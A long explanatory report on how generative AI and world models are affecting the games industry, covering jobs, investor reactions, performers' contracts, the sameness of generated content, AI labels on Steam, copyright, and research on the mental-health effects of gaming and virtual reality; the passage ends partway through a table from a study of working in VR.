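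Budgets of that size are no longer unusual. Britain's competition regulator reported in 2023 that publishers were approving large games with development budgets of $200 million or more, up from a typical $50 million to $150 million about five years earlier. 3DM also cites expensive projects, rising development costs and reorganizations at big companies as background to this year's cuts. The most prominent cases include Electronic Arts, Ubisoft and Xbox.

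These causes fit 2023 and 2024 better than they fit 2026. The pandemic boom ended four years ago and interest rates began to fall in late 2024, yet cuts have increased again. High budgets and pressure for returns remain. PC Gamer's *One third of US games industry workers were laid off* (2026) set the layoffs beside a report of "record performance", and 3DM notes that Sony recently cut people who had worked on *Ghost of Yōtei*, a game that sold well. AI is a plausible contributor to the new rise, since coding agents improved enormously in the same period, but these figures show only that the two happened at the same time. AI is a poor explanation for the 2024 peak, and generated worlds don't explain it at all, because the best public example then was a blurry imitation of *Minecraft*.

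### What happened to freelancers

Surveys can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that happened in those years. Studies of freelance websites come closer because they can compare work that AI does well with work it does badly, on the same site and in the same months.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, analyzed about 1.4 million job posts from a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skill. Image generators had a similar effect on posts for image creation, including graphic design and 3D modeling, which fell by 17%. The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and paid better.

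Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed individual freelancers instead of job posts. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in the most exposed occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Those exposed to image generators also lost work and income. A record of good work didn't protect freelancers, and if anything, the most successful ones lost more.

These studies are the best evidence that AI tools replace tasks, and 3D modeling is a task that games need. But both cover the first months after the tools came out, when the models were far weaker than today's. Freelance work also differs from studio work. A freelance client buys one logo or script and can drop the seller the next day, while a studio artist also sits in meetings, fixes other people's files and knows how the game is supposed to look. Game companies do buy a lot of art and testing from outside contractors,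 however, and I expect the effect to reach those contractors before permanent staff.

### What game creators asked of a world model

Before Microsoft researchers finished building their world model, Muse, they asked 27 game makers, at small studios and a large one, what they would want from it (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, *Nature*, 2025). The interviewees described creative work as a long cycle in which they try many variations, keep a few, change them by hand and start again from the result.

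Kanervisto and colleagues drew three requirements from this. The model's output should be consistent with the game's rules and look. It should be diverse, so that one starting point leads to several different continuations. It should also be persistent, meaning that if a designer pastes a new character or object into a frame, the model keeps it and works it into what follows. The researchers tested Muse on all three and found that pasted objects survived much more reliably when the model received several edited frames instead of one.

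The requirements that creators described in interviews fit a sketching tool that a designer controls, which is some reason to think that world models will help developers before replacing them. But the people who set a studio's headcount may want something else. Muse's training data is a stronger reason. The model learned from about seven years' worth of recorded human play in a single game, *Bleeding Edge*, which Ninja Theory had designed, built, released and run online. A model of this kind can't replace the team that makes the game it learns from, though it could reduce the work on a sequel.

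### The fall in game shares

Investors reacted to Project Genie as though replacement were much closer. After Google released it on January 29, 2026, Unity's shares fell by more than 20%, and those of Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, and Roblox, a platform for user-made games, fell by over 10% each. Project Genie was an "experimental research prototype" for adult subscribers in the United States, and its worlds lasted one minute. It lacked some abilities Google had shown the previous August, such as changing the world during play.

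Naavik called the reaction a category error because it thinks world models and game engines don't compete. It expects developers to use world models for early sketches and rough layouts, then rebuild them in an engine. It also pointed out that AI often makes a project feel 80% finished very quickly, but most of the difficulty is in the last 20%.

Naavik's description of the product was right, and it mostly still fits Genie 4. But a share price reflects expected profits many years ahead, so investors didn't have to believe that Genie could already replace Unity. If they came to see a one-in-four chance that world models would eventually destroy 80% of Unity's value, a 20% fall was the correct response. Whether one in four was too high depends on what happens in the 2030s, so Naavik, which sells advice to game companies, can't settle it by listing the faults of a prototype.

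A fall in share prices may indirectly lead a company to hire less, because it makes new money more expensive to raise and reduces the value of staff shares. To show that this happened, someone would have to find projects that lost their funding because of AI. Investment in games didn't stop immediately. The same issue of Naavik's newsletter reported that Ares Interactive had raised $70 million to build free-to-play games, although the investors had probably agreed to that deal before Genie's release.

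Investors' hopes for AI may lead to more job losses than their fears about it. In September 2025, a group of investors agreed to buy Electronic Arts for $55 billion, $20 billion of it borrowed. The *Financial Times* reported that they were counting on AI to cut the company's costs. Owners with that much debt to repay have a reason to cut staff whether or not the AI tools work.

### What performers won

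Voice and motion-capture performers are the only group in the American games industry with detailed contract terms on AI. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, began a strike against major game companies in July 2024, largely over AI. The performers went back to work in June 2025 and approved a new agreement in July, with 95% voting in favor.

The terms cover digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's voice or movement. A company must get the performer's consent before using a replica, disclose how it intends to use it, and pay for the use. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company can't keep producing new lines with the strikers' voices. Pay rose by 15.17% immediately, with further increases of 3% in each of the following three years.

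These terms matter for talking characters, because a character that improvises needs a voice for lines nobody has written yet. In May 2025, while the strike was still on, *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who answered players in an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had agreed to it, but SAG-AFTRA filed a labor complaint against the Epic Games subsidiary responsible, arguing that the company had replaced performers' work with AI without bargaining over it first.

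The agreement protects people whom a company copies, but it does much less for actors who aren't hired because a company uses a synthetic voice instead. If that voice doesn't resemble a particular actor, the company doesn't need any particular actor's consent. The agreement also binds only the companies that signed it, and it doesn't cover artists, designers or programmers. Many of them would like something similar. In GDC's January survey, 82% of American respondents supported unions for game workers, though only 2% belonged to one at their own company.

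### More makers, more games

Optimists argue that AI will let people make games that otherwise wouldn't exist. Someone with a good idea but no team can't make a large game today, so an AI tool that lets them make it takes nobody's job. A German solo developer told GDC that it was acceptable to use AI for anything beyond the reach of one person and a few freelancers, adding, "It is worse to NOT make the game." Something similar happened when engines such as Unity became cheap and online stores opened to everyone. Thousands of people who would never have worked for a publisher began selling games, and some of them invented genres that the big studios then copied. If AI does the same on a larger scale, output could grow faster than productivity, and by the formula above employment would rise.

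Some evidence supports this. The *2026 Unity Game Development Report* (Axler, 2026) found that studios see big opportunities in small games, although Unity sells the software they would use. An executive at a small Californian studio told GDC that AI let the team achieve more than it otherwise could. The November survey also seems to show that small studios are safer places to work, since 68% of large studios had made layoffs in the past year, compared with 14% of young independent ones.

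That last comparison mostly reflects studio size. Suppose every worker has a 2% chance of being laid off in a year, independently of the others. A studio of ten then has an 18% chance of laying off at least one person, while a studio of 250 is almost certain to. The share of individuals who lost their jobs is a fairer measure, and in the January edition the gap was small, with 19% at large studios and 15% at independent ones.

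Some independent developers also avoid generative AI, even though they are supposed to gain the most from it. GamesRadar+'s *It creates lesser games* is about 25 of them. Their refusal won't stop others from using the tools, but it suggests that many people make games because they enjoy the work and won't hand it over to save money.

Demand is the harder problem, because more games provide more paid work only if players spend more in total, or if spending shifts toward games that employ more people for each dollar. The number of games on sale was already growing while companies cut jobs, so growth in releases alone doesn't protect employment. A growing market can also push out existing producers. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examined an online image marketplace after it admitted AI-made images. The number of images and sellers grew and buyers were better off, but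 sellers who didn't use AI lost ground to the newcomers, and some left.

Players get attached to particular games, worlds and studios, while someone buying a stock image of a sunset needs only one and doesn't much care who made it. This difference favors the optimists. Still, the most likely outcome of cheaper tools is that many more people will make games and a smaller share of them will earn a living from it. Hobbyists only gain from this change. A laid-off environment artist with 100 job applications out is unlikely to see it as a gain, and an artist who uses the tools to make a game alone will compete with everyone else who can now do the same.

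## Will generated games become more alike?

Generated games will probably become more alike on average, as long as most people make them with the same few models and short requests. In the best-known experiment, AI help made short stories better but more similar to each other. Most of the evidence comes from text, however, so it is still a hypothesis that generated worlds will follow the same pattern. Even if games do become more alike on average, the number of unusual ones could grow.

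### Better games, less variety

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of a body of works, and it can happen even while every work improves. Suppose three developers each make an adventure game, and players rate each game's quality from 0 to 10 and its tone from 0 (cozy) to 100 (terrifying). All three developers then remake their games with the same AI assistant.

| | Quality alone | Tone alone | Quality with the assistant | Tone with the assistant |
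|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 5 | 10 | 7 | 30 |
| Game B | 6 | 50 | 7 | 50 |
| Game C | 7 | 90 | 8 | 70 |

A common measure of variety is the average distance between works:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of works, $d(x_i, x_j)$ is the distance between two of them, and the fraction divides the total by the number of pairs. The original games are 40, 40 and 80 points apart in tone, an average of 53. With the assistant, the distances fall to 20, 20 and 40, an average of 27. Each developer has a better game and would happily use the assistant again, but the players who wanted something very cozy or very frightening are worse off.

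Real works differ in many ways besides tone, so researchers usually compare their embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that software computes from a text or picture. Works with similar content get similar numbers. The usual score, cosine similarity, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the works have little in common.

### Why a thousand castles might look the same

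If a thousand players each ask a world model for "a castle", their castles might look alike, partly because the model's training footage contains far more video of popular games than of obscure ones. Companies that collect video from the same websites may build models with the same bias, in which case switching to a rival's model wouldn't add much variety.

Tuning a model towards what raters like can narrow its output further. If 60% of raters prefer a gray Gothic castle and 40% prefer a sandstone fort, a model tuned to win as many of the raters' comparisons as possible would draw the castle every time, while a model that matched their preferences would draw the fort 40% of the time.

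A request for a game world leaves nearly every detail open, including the building material, the weather and who lives there. The model fills these gaps with whatever is most typical. Fast models may produce even less variety, because the distillation that speeds them up can drop rarer outputs.

All of these causes are plausible for world models, but none has been confirmed there. The one about fast models would be easy to test by generating a thousand castles with the slow teacher and a thousand with the fast student, then counting how many kinds of castle each produced.

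### Stories written with AI ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to get no AI help, the option of one starting idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

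When writers had one AI idea available, novelty ratings for their stories rose by 5.4%, and with five ideas they rose by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which included whether the story could become a book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. The least creative writers gained most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. But the stories written with AI ideas were also closer to the average story in their group, by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are small on that scale, but they are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range covered by the stories written alone.

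This is a modest effect, but it came from three sentences of AI text at the start of a story that a person then wrote. A world model produces the whole scene, so its effect could be larger. The stories were almost as similar when writers were offered five ideas as when they were offered one.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Using AI may reduce variety even if people use different models, because the models tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

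In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the original work compared these scores only with those of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they can score high even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Still, 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time that they collected from 15 newer models included a river.

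Neither group collected human answers for comparison, but in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories by models and people. They took 44 prompts and some well-liked stories from a Reddit writing forum, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Software then compared a reference story with two candidates and picked the one with the more similar plot. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, the software picked that candidate 80 to 90% of the time for six of the seven larger models. When they came from two different people, it picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. Human readers showed the same pattern in a smaller test.

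The least repetitive model, at 62.6%, was a version of the open model OLMo from before its developers tuned it on people's preferences. This fits the idea that such tuning reduces variety. (Two later versions of OLMo were also in the test and often wrote close matches, which lowers the score of all three.)

This is better evidence of sameness than the metaphors, but the comparison still favors people, because the human stories came from many authors with different lives, while each model received the same short, impersonal prompt. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), giving models individual author biographies and more complex instructions cut the average similarity of their texts from 0.682 to 0.580. Within genres, the AI texts were on average more varied than the human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also raised diversity through prompting, whereas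 Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid hardly helped. Adding specific details may work better because it replaces the model's defaults instead of ruling out a few of them.

### From stories to pictures and games

Websites are closer to games than stories are, because they combine pictures, layout and code. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) studied 73 promotional sites that graduate students built with Lovable, a tool that turns descriptions into working websites. Each student chose a different real business, and the grading rewarded original design. Even so, software sorted 64 of the sites into six recurring looks, though other settings gave between three and twelve.

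Nine students who recorded themselves at work voiced 440 judgments of the results, such as "good" or "cute", and only 3.4% of these mentioned originality. In the wider class, students with typical sites were about as satisfied as those with unusual ones. Students can't tell that their sites look alike without seeing each other's, and someone alone in a generated world would have the same difficulty.

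Boussioux and colleagues had no matching set of websites made without AI, so they can't say how much of the similarity Lovable caused. Earlier research they cite found that websites grew more alike after 2007, partly because designers shared code libraries and had to make pages fit phones.

Zhou and Lee (2024) found that the average novelty of images on an online art platform fell as artists adopted image generators. A 2025 follow-up found a similar fall, but the artists who used AI made so many more images that they contributed more novel work in total.

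The evidence on games themselves is limited. *ScriptDoctor* (2025) suggests that games written by language models may be at best minor variations on small games in their training data. In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026), Madanamootoo and Alla studied plans that independent developers made on an AI platform. They found clusters of similar projects and concluded that a wider range of games was "not demonstrated". Madanamootoo co-founded the platform, which makes this unflattering conclusion more believable.

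Most tests of generated games measure quality rather than variety. *AAAWorld* (2026) scores AI-made games by how much of a reference game's quality they achieve, using 1,001 games from the online store Steam. A developer could raise that score with a thousand good games that all felt the same. The diversity test of Microsoft's world model Muse covered only one game, so it doesn't show whether thousands of people making their own requests would get different worlds.

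### Ten thousand bowls of oatmeal

Game developers faced this problem long before world models. In a 2016 essay on building generators, recommended by FlowingData (2016), the game researcher Kate Compton described a program that makes 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal. The oats are arranged differently in every bowl, but a person looking at them just sees a lot of oatmeal. Compton argued that a generator's outputs need to differ in ways people notice and, preferably, remember.

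*No Man's Sky*, released in August 2016, became the standard example. Its rules could produce $2^{64}$ planets, more than 18 quintillion. After a few dozen planets, many players found they had seen most of what the rules could do. They were also angry about missing features, especially multiplayer, and the game's user rating on Steam fell to "mostly negative".

Its studio, Hello Games, kept releasing free updates that added bases to build, vehicles, proper multiplayer and, in several rounds, more varied planets. By late 2024 the overall rating had climbed to "very positive". The updates changed so much at once that we can't tell how much the new planets contributed to the recovery. But the recovery does suggest that players will accept a lot of similar scenery if they have varied things to do.

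A world model isn't limited to a fixed set of parts as *No Man's Sky* was, but the castles it generates can still seem alike to players. Two runs from the same request will differ in almost every pixel, so a measure that counted those differences would show enormous variety even if players noticed little.

### Half of new Steam games declare AI

Steam provides a record of how many games contain AI-made material, but it doesn't track how similar games are. In 2023 Valve, which runs the store, turned away some games with AI art because the developers couldn't show they had the rights to it. Since January 2024, it has generally accepted such games if the developer declares the AI content. The rules distinguish material made in advance from material that AI generates while someone plays, as it would in a game built on a world model. For the latter, developers must also explain how they prevent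 illegal content.

Valve rewrote the form in January 2026. According to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026), the form now covers AI content that players see or hear, but not tools that developers use behind the scenes. A game with one AI-made texture therefore needs a label, but a game might not need one even if an AI agent wrote all its code.

The yearly figures below come from GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, and the November figures come from Output Lag. Both used counts by SteamDB, an independent site that tracks the Steam store.

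| Period | New games | Declaring AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% |
| 2026, to the end of November | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% |
| November 2026 alone | 5,253 | 2,790 | 53% |

The rise has been faster than close observers expected. fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam* counted every game released between July 2023 and July 2026 and projected that the share would pass 50% in 2027 or 2028. Some of the growth comes from relabeling. Among AI games with significant revenue, 22% added the label after release, many around the time of the January 2026 rewrite.

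松本 (2026) found in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* that most declarations for October's releases concerned art. Players also complain about the art. Aftermath quoted one critic who was tired of seeing "always the same crap" among upcoming games, such as a "generic anime girl". Many Reddit users said they would put AI games on their ignore lists, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI now powers 20% of new Steam games*. 松本 reports calls for a filter to hide such games altogether. These complaints show that some players notice a common style, but they come from people who already dislike AI art.

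Few of these games attract many players. Fragwyz estimates that a game that declares its use of AI is about 55% as likely as others to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales. According to GamesRadar+, Alinea Analytics found that 83% of the games, demos and expansions launched in November never had more than ten players at once. The AI label also covers hits such as *Arc Raiders*, so it is a poor guide to quality.

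The volume is causing trouble for other developers. Valve now requires them to run a game for at least five minutes before submitting it, as Harper (2026) reported in *Valve Forces Steam Devs To Play Their Own Games*. Valve also canceled its February 2027 Next Fest, an event where small studios show demos, because of long delays in reviewing submissions. It hasn't blamed AI for the cancellation. But if small, unusual games lose one of their few chances to attract attention, the games people play could become more alike even as the store grows.

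### Mario, Zelda and the law

Generated games are most clearly alike when they copy an existing game. When Google opened Project Genie in January 2026, Jay Peters of The Verge used it to make playable imitations of *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*, according to Kotaku. Peters was surprised when the imitation of Zelda's hero, Link, opened a paraglider in midair. *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (Nintendo Life, 2026) quotes him as saying that the model had probably learned this from videos of people playing the game. Google had told Peters that it trained Genie mainly on public data from the web.

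Shortly before Peters published, Project Genie began rejecting requests for worlds based on *Super Mario 64*, citing the interests of "third-party content providers". Rights holders also had some clips removed from social media, as ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reported.

In the United States, copyright protects a game's art, code and distinctive characters, but not its rules or genre. In 2012 a federal court found that a phone game infringed the copyright in *Tetris* by copying the look of its pieces and board. Distributing a generated game that lets people play as Link, the hero of *Zelda*, is therefore legally risky, even if the model stores no copy of *Zelda*. US courts have not settled whether a company may train a model on copyrighted material without permission.

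The law gives prompt writers less protection. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give someone enough control over the output to count as its author. If that view holds, rivals could freely copy a world made only with prompts. That would encourage cloning, which Valve has already acknowledged is a problem on Steam, according to PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem*.

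Copyright law can't do much to stop generated games from becoming more alike. Rights holders can use it to remove imitations of Mario, but a thousand similar castles infringe nobody's rights if each one is an average of many games instead of a copy of one.

### Games that nobody would have funded

Optimists reply that the existing market already leaves many tastes unserved. Suppose a small game costs $250,000 to make and sells for $20, of which the developer keeps $14 after the store's share. It needs nearly 18,000 buyers to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, it needs only about 360, and a game about beekeeping in medieval Wales might find that many. A world that someone generates for fun needs no players besides its maker. Players' spending is also already concentrated on a few games, as fragwyz estimates that the top 1% of games on Steam earn about 94% of the revenue.

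This can be true even if the average distance between games falls. The three original games in the example have tones of 10, 50 and 90. Adding 20 near-copies of the middle one and one new game at 0, cozier than any before it, lowers the average distance from 53 to about 11. But no game has disappeared, and players who wanted a cozier game can now have one. Whether this is a loss depends on whether those players can find the new game among the copies.

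An unusual idea doesn't guarantee an unusual game, which weakens the optimists' case. The beekeeper may choose the subject but leave the faces, music and pacing to the model's defaults. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories mixed more genres as AI did more of the creative work, from 3.45 genres per story without AI to 4.07 with the most AI involvement. But they also shifted from personal experience towards popular genres such as fantasy and science fiction.

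Researchers could settle part of this by collecting requests from several hundred people, having world models and human designers each build worlds from them, and asking players to sort the results into kinds. They would test both short and detailed requests, since the studies of text suggest that detail matters a lot. If the world models produced as many kinds of world as the designers when given detailed requests, better tools for describing a world could solve much of the problem.

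The other part is what people play. If the unusual games gain players over several years, the optimists are right, whatever happens to the average. If playing time concentrates on fewer kinds of game, the extra releases haven't helped. Anyone can count releases on Steam, but only the company running the model would have records of the worlds people generate privately.

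## What do studies of video games and virtual reality say about harm?

Time spent on video games seems to have little or no effect on the average player's well-being, although a small share of players lose control of their gaming and suffer as a result. Virtual reality headsets make many people uncomfortable and leave some with a brief feeling that the world is unreal. Almost nobody has studied prolonged use of generated worlds, so this evidence comes from ordinary games and virtual reality.

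One reason for the gap is that systems such as Genie 4 have very short sessions, so they barely allow long use yet. The closest studies from 2026 are small or unfinished. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which the same people would play with both a chatbot character that keeps no record of its world and a system that does. It would measure their enjoyment and attachment to the characters over three sessions, but it was still being designed in June.

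*A Generative AI Driven Interactive Narrative Serious Game for Stress Relief* (2026) reports a 14-day randomized pilot among college students, in which an AI-driven story game appeared to reduce stress. The control group received no intervention, so the benefit could have come from the game's therapy-based content, its novelty, the students' expectations or the habit of reflecting every day, rather than from the AI.

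*From Prompts to Worlds* (2026) examines people making 3D worlds with AI and suggests that their sense of presence may come and go depending on whether the scenery matches their expectations. None of these studies can show how spending every evening in a generated world for a year would affect someone.

### Losing control of play

The World Health Organization (WHO) includes gaming disorder in its current classification of diseases, the ICD-11. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people with the disorder have impaired control over their gaming, put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and keep playing or play more despite bad consequences. The pattern must also seriously impair their family life, education, work or another important area, normally for at least 12 months. Someone who plays 40 hours a week but keeps up with work, friends and family doesn't meet this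 definition.

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, lists a similar "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study. A diagnosis requires significant distress or impairment and at least five of nine symptoms within a year. The number of ways to have five or more of the nine is

$$\binom{9}{5}+\binom{9}{6}+\binom{9}{7}+\binom{9}{8}+\binom{9}{9}=256$$

and two people who each have five symptoms may share only one of them. Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, discuss this variety as a common criticism of the diagnosis. They also note that one of the nine symptoms, playing to escape a bad mood, is common among players who don't have the disorder.

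Critics argue that excessive gaming is often a way of coping with depression or anxiety, and that calling it a disorder stigmatizes an ordinary hobby. Nagata and colleagues reply that many psychiatric conditions overlap and that a way of coping can become a disorder. The dispute affects treatment, because a doctor who sees gaming as a symptom of depression would treat the depression first. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change habits of thought and behavior, has the best evidence of any treatment for problematic gaming, but Nagata and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence in this field as low to moderate.

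### Why estimates run from 2% to 10%

*Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (2021) pooled 53 studies with 226,247 participants. *Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compared that analysis with eight others of the same kind. A study cited in *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore* applied WHO's criteria to 560 people in China and Britain.

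| Basis of the estimate | Share with gaming disorder |
|---|---|
| 560 people, WHO criteria | 1.8% |
| Pooled studies with stricter sampling | 1.96% |
| All 53 pooled studies | 3.05% |
| Median of nine pooled analyses | 6.2% |
| Adolescents and young adults, from the overview by Nagata and colleagues | 6–10% |

Much of this spread comes from how researchers measure the disorder. In the analysis of 53 studies, the choice of questionnaire accounted for 77% of the variance between estimates. Estimates also depend on who is sampled. In the analyses that Poon and colleagues compared, the median estimate was 8.2% among gamers and 3.1% in the general population, which includes people who never play. Rates are also higher among men and boys than among women and girls, by about 2.5 to 1 in the 53 studies.

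Questionnaires can also inflate the figure by flagging people who don't have the disorder. If a share $p$ of people have it, and a questionnaire detects a share $s$ of them but wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else, the survey will report

$$p_{\text{reported}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 2% of people have the disorder, and a questionnaire correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 6.7% of people, and nearly three quarters of those flagged would not have the disorder. Most of the studies behind the higher estimates used questionnaires, not clinical interviews, so false positives could explain much of the gap.

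For the general population, 2 to 3% therefore seems more believable than 6 to 10%, but it is far from certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the stricter estimate runs from 0.19% to 17.12%. Poon and colleagues cite a total of 2.87 billion players worldwide, so even a 2% rate would mean 57 million people.

### Why asking people how much they play can mislead

Many older studies asked people how much they played and how they felt, then looked for a correlation. But people are poor judges of their own playing time. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.49 between reported and logged play, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In an earlier study of *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, players' estimates increased by only about half an hour for each extra hour the game recorded.

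Such errors can hide a real link or create a false one. Random errors weaken any correlation, so a true value of 0.20 would show up as about 0.10. But errors may also depend on mood. Suppose two people each play 10 hours a week. One is depressed and guesses 15 hours, while the other is content and guesses 8. The survey would then wrongly show that the unhappier person plays more.

Even accurate records of playing time can't show on their own whether gaming makes people unhappy. Someone who loses a job may play more because they have more free time, and feel worse because they have no income. A survey taken on a single day would find that heavy players are unhappier, even if gaming was the best part of their week.

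### What play records show

Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022), in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, got around part of this problem by following people over time. Seven publishers supplied the play records of 38,935 adults, each for one of seven games, including *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, *Apex Legends* and *Gran Turismo Sport*. The players answered questions about their mood and life satisfaction up to three times over six weeks. The analysis compared players with their own usual level instead of with each other. In simplified form,

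$$W_{i,t}-\bar{W}_i = a\,(W_{i,t-1}-\bar{W}_i) + b\,(P_{i,t-1}-\bar{P}_i) + \text{error}$$

Here $W_{i,t}$ is the well-being of player $i$ in fortnight $t$, $P_{i,t-1}$ is that player's average daily hours of play in the previous fortnight, and the bars mark the player's own averages. $a$ measures how much a good or bad spell carries over into the next fortnight, and $b$ is the estimated effect of an extra daily hour of play. Because the equation compares each player with their own averages, stable differences such as a cheerful temperament can't distort $b$, but temporary changes such as losing a job in week three still can.

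For mood, $b$ was about 0.03 points on a 13-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.16. For life satisfaction, it was −0.04 on an 11-point scale, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.09. Vuorre and colleagues estimate that people notice a change in mood only when it reaches about 0.26 points, so an average player would need to play roughly ten more hours a day to notice a difference.

People's reasons for playing mattered more than how long they played. When players' enjoyment of a game for its own sake was one point above their usual level on a seven-point motivation scale, their life satisfaction was later 0.18 points higher. When the pressure they felt to play was one point above usual, their life satisfaction was later 0.11 points lower, though that estimate was less certain.

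The study's main weakness is its sample. At most 3% of invited players responded for any game, and for some games only about one in a thousand or fewer did. Participants who later dropped out were younger and less satisfied with their lives than those who stayed. Vuorre and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that the missing players had felt better or worse than first assumed, and the estimated effect became negative or positive depending on the assumption. They also discarded sessions of more than ten hours as probable recording errors, although some may have been real.

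An average effect near zero can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an extra daily hour lowers mood by two points for 2% of players and doesn't affect anyone else. The average effect would be −0.04 points, well inside the interval that Vuorre and colleagues found. Their result is therefore compatible with the existence of gaming disorder.

Later studies with logged play have mostly agreed. Ballou, Sewall and colleagues followed Xbox players for three months and found no link between playing time and well-being large enough for a player to notice, in either direction (*Registered report evidence suggests no relationship between objectively tracked video game playtime*, 2023). Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues found no link between the two among 703 American adults, using records of play across 150 Nintendo games instead of only one game per person (*Perceived value of video games,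 but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, 2025). But more than half of the participants had no recorded play in the two weeks before the survey, and the results were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

Participants in the Nintendo study who thought gaming fitted well with their work, relationships and routines did report better well-being. This may mean that fitting games into one's life protects well-being, or that contented people judge their hobbies more kindly.

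Playing late at night is a partial exception. Földes studied 1,578 adults in Britain and the United States, using records from Nintendo, Xbox and Steam. For each extra ten minutes of average daily play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., the estimated chance of reporting poor sleep quality was about 0.9 percentage points higher. Sleep duration, daytime sleepiness and well-being hardly varied with late-night play. Players may be too excited to sleep well after a late game, but people who already sleep badly may also play to pass the time at night.

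A satisfying game doesn't necessarily keep people playing. *All BANG, little buck* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2026) combined a month of daily surveys from 555 Americans with their play records, and also analyzed sessions by about 9,000 players of *PowerWash Simulator*. Players who felt free, capable and connected to others in a game also tended to feel better in other ways. But these in-game feelings barely predicted how long they played or how soon they came back. This is some evidence that a more fulfilling world isn't necessarily harder to leave, though both samples played conventional games.

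### When the real world feels unreal

Derealization is a feeling that the world is unreal or dreamlike, and depersonalization is a similar detachment from oneself. In *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder*, Gatus, Jamieson and Stevenson (2022) propose that virtual reality can cause brief episodes of these feelings in healthy people. They write that brief episodes often pass without treatment, while the chronic form can last for years. They also propose that the feelings arise when the brain's predictions about signals from inside the body go wrong.

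In 2010 Frederick Aardema and colleagues tested 30 people before and after they explored a virtual environment. Afterwards, participants reported more dissociation (feeling detached from themselves or their surroundings) and felt less present in the real world. The increase was greater in people who already had such experiences or became absorbed easily. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't separate the effect of virtual reality from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

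Peckmann, Kannen and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with follow-up measurements, reported in *Virtual reality induces symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (2022). They also found that virtual reality caused these symptoms, which PsyPost's *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (2022) describes as mild and short-lived. The trial tested only one game, and only on healthy volunteers, so it doesn't show how people with a raised risk of psychosis, an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress would react.

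The symptoms don't seem to accumulate with use, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications* (Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann, 2023) surveyed 754 headset users about their use over six months, and the results suggest that longer use is not linked to more symptoms. However, people who felt strange after using a headset may have stopped, and a survey of current users would miss them.

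### Forty hours in a headset

For *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (2022), Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues asked university staff and researchers to do their normal jobs in a Meta Quest 2 headset for five eight-hour days. The participants also spent a week at a matching physical desk, and half of them did that week first. Sixteen people finished. Two others dropped out on their first day in the headset, one with a migraine and the other with nausea, anxiety and disorientation.

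| Measure | Headset | Desk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator sickness (higher is worse) | 34.3 | 9.2 |
| Mental and physical workload, out of 100 | 46.5 | 34.4 |
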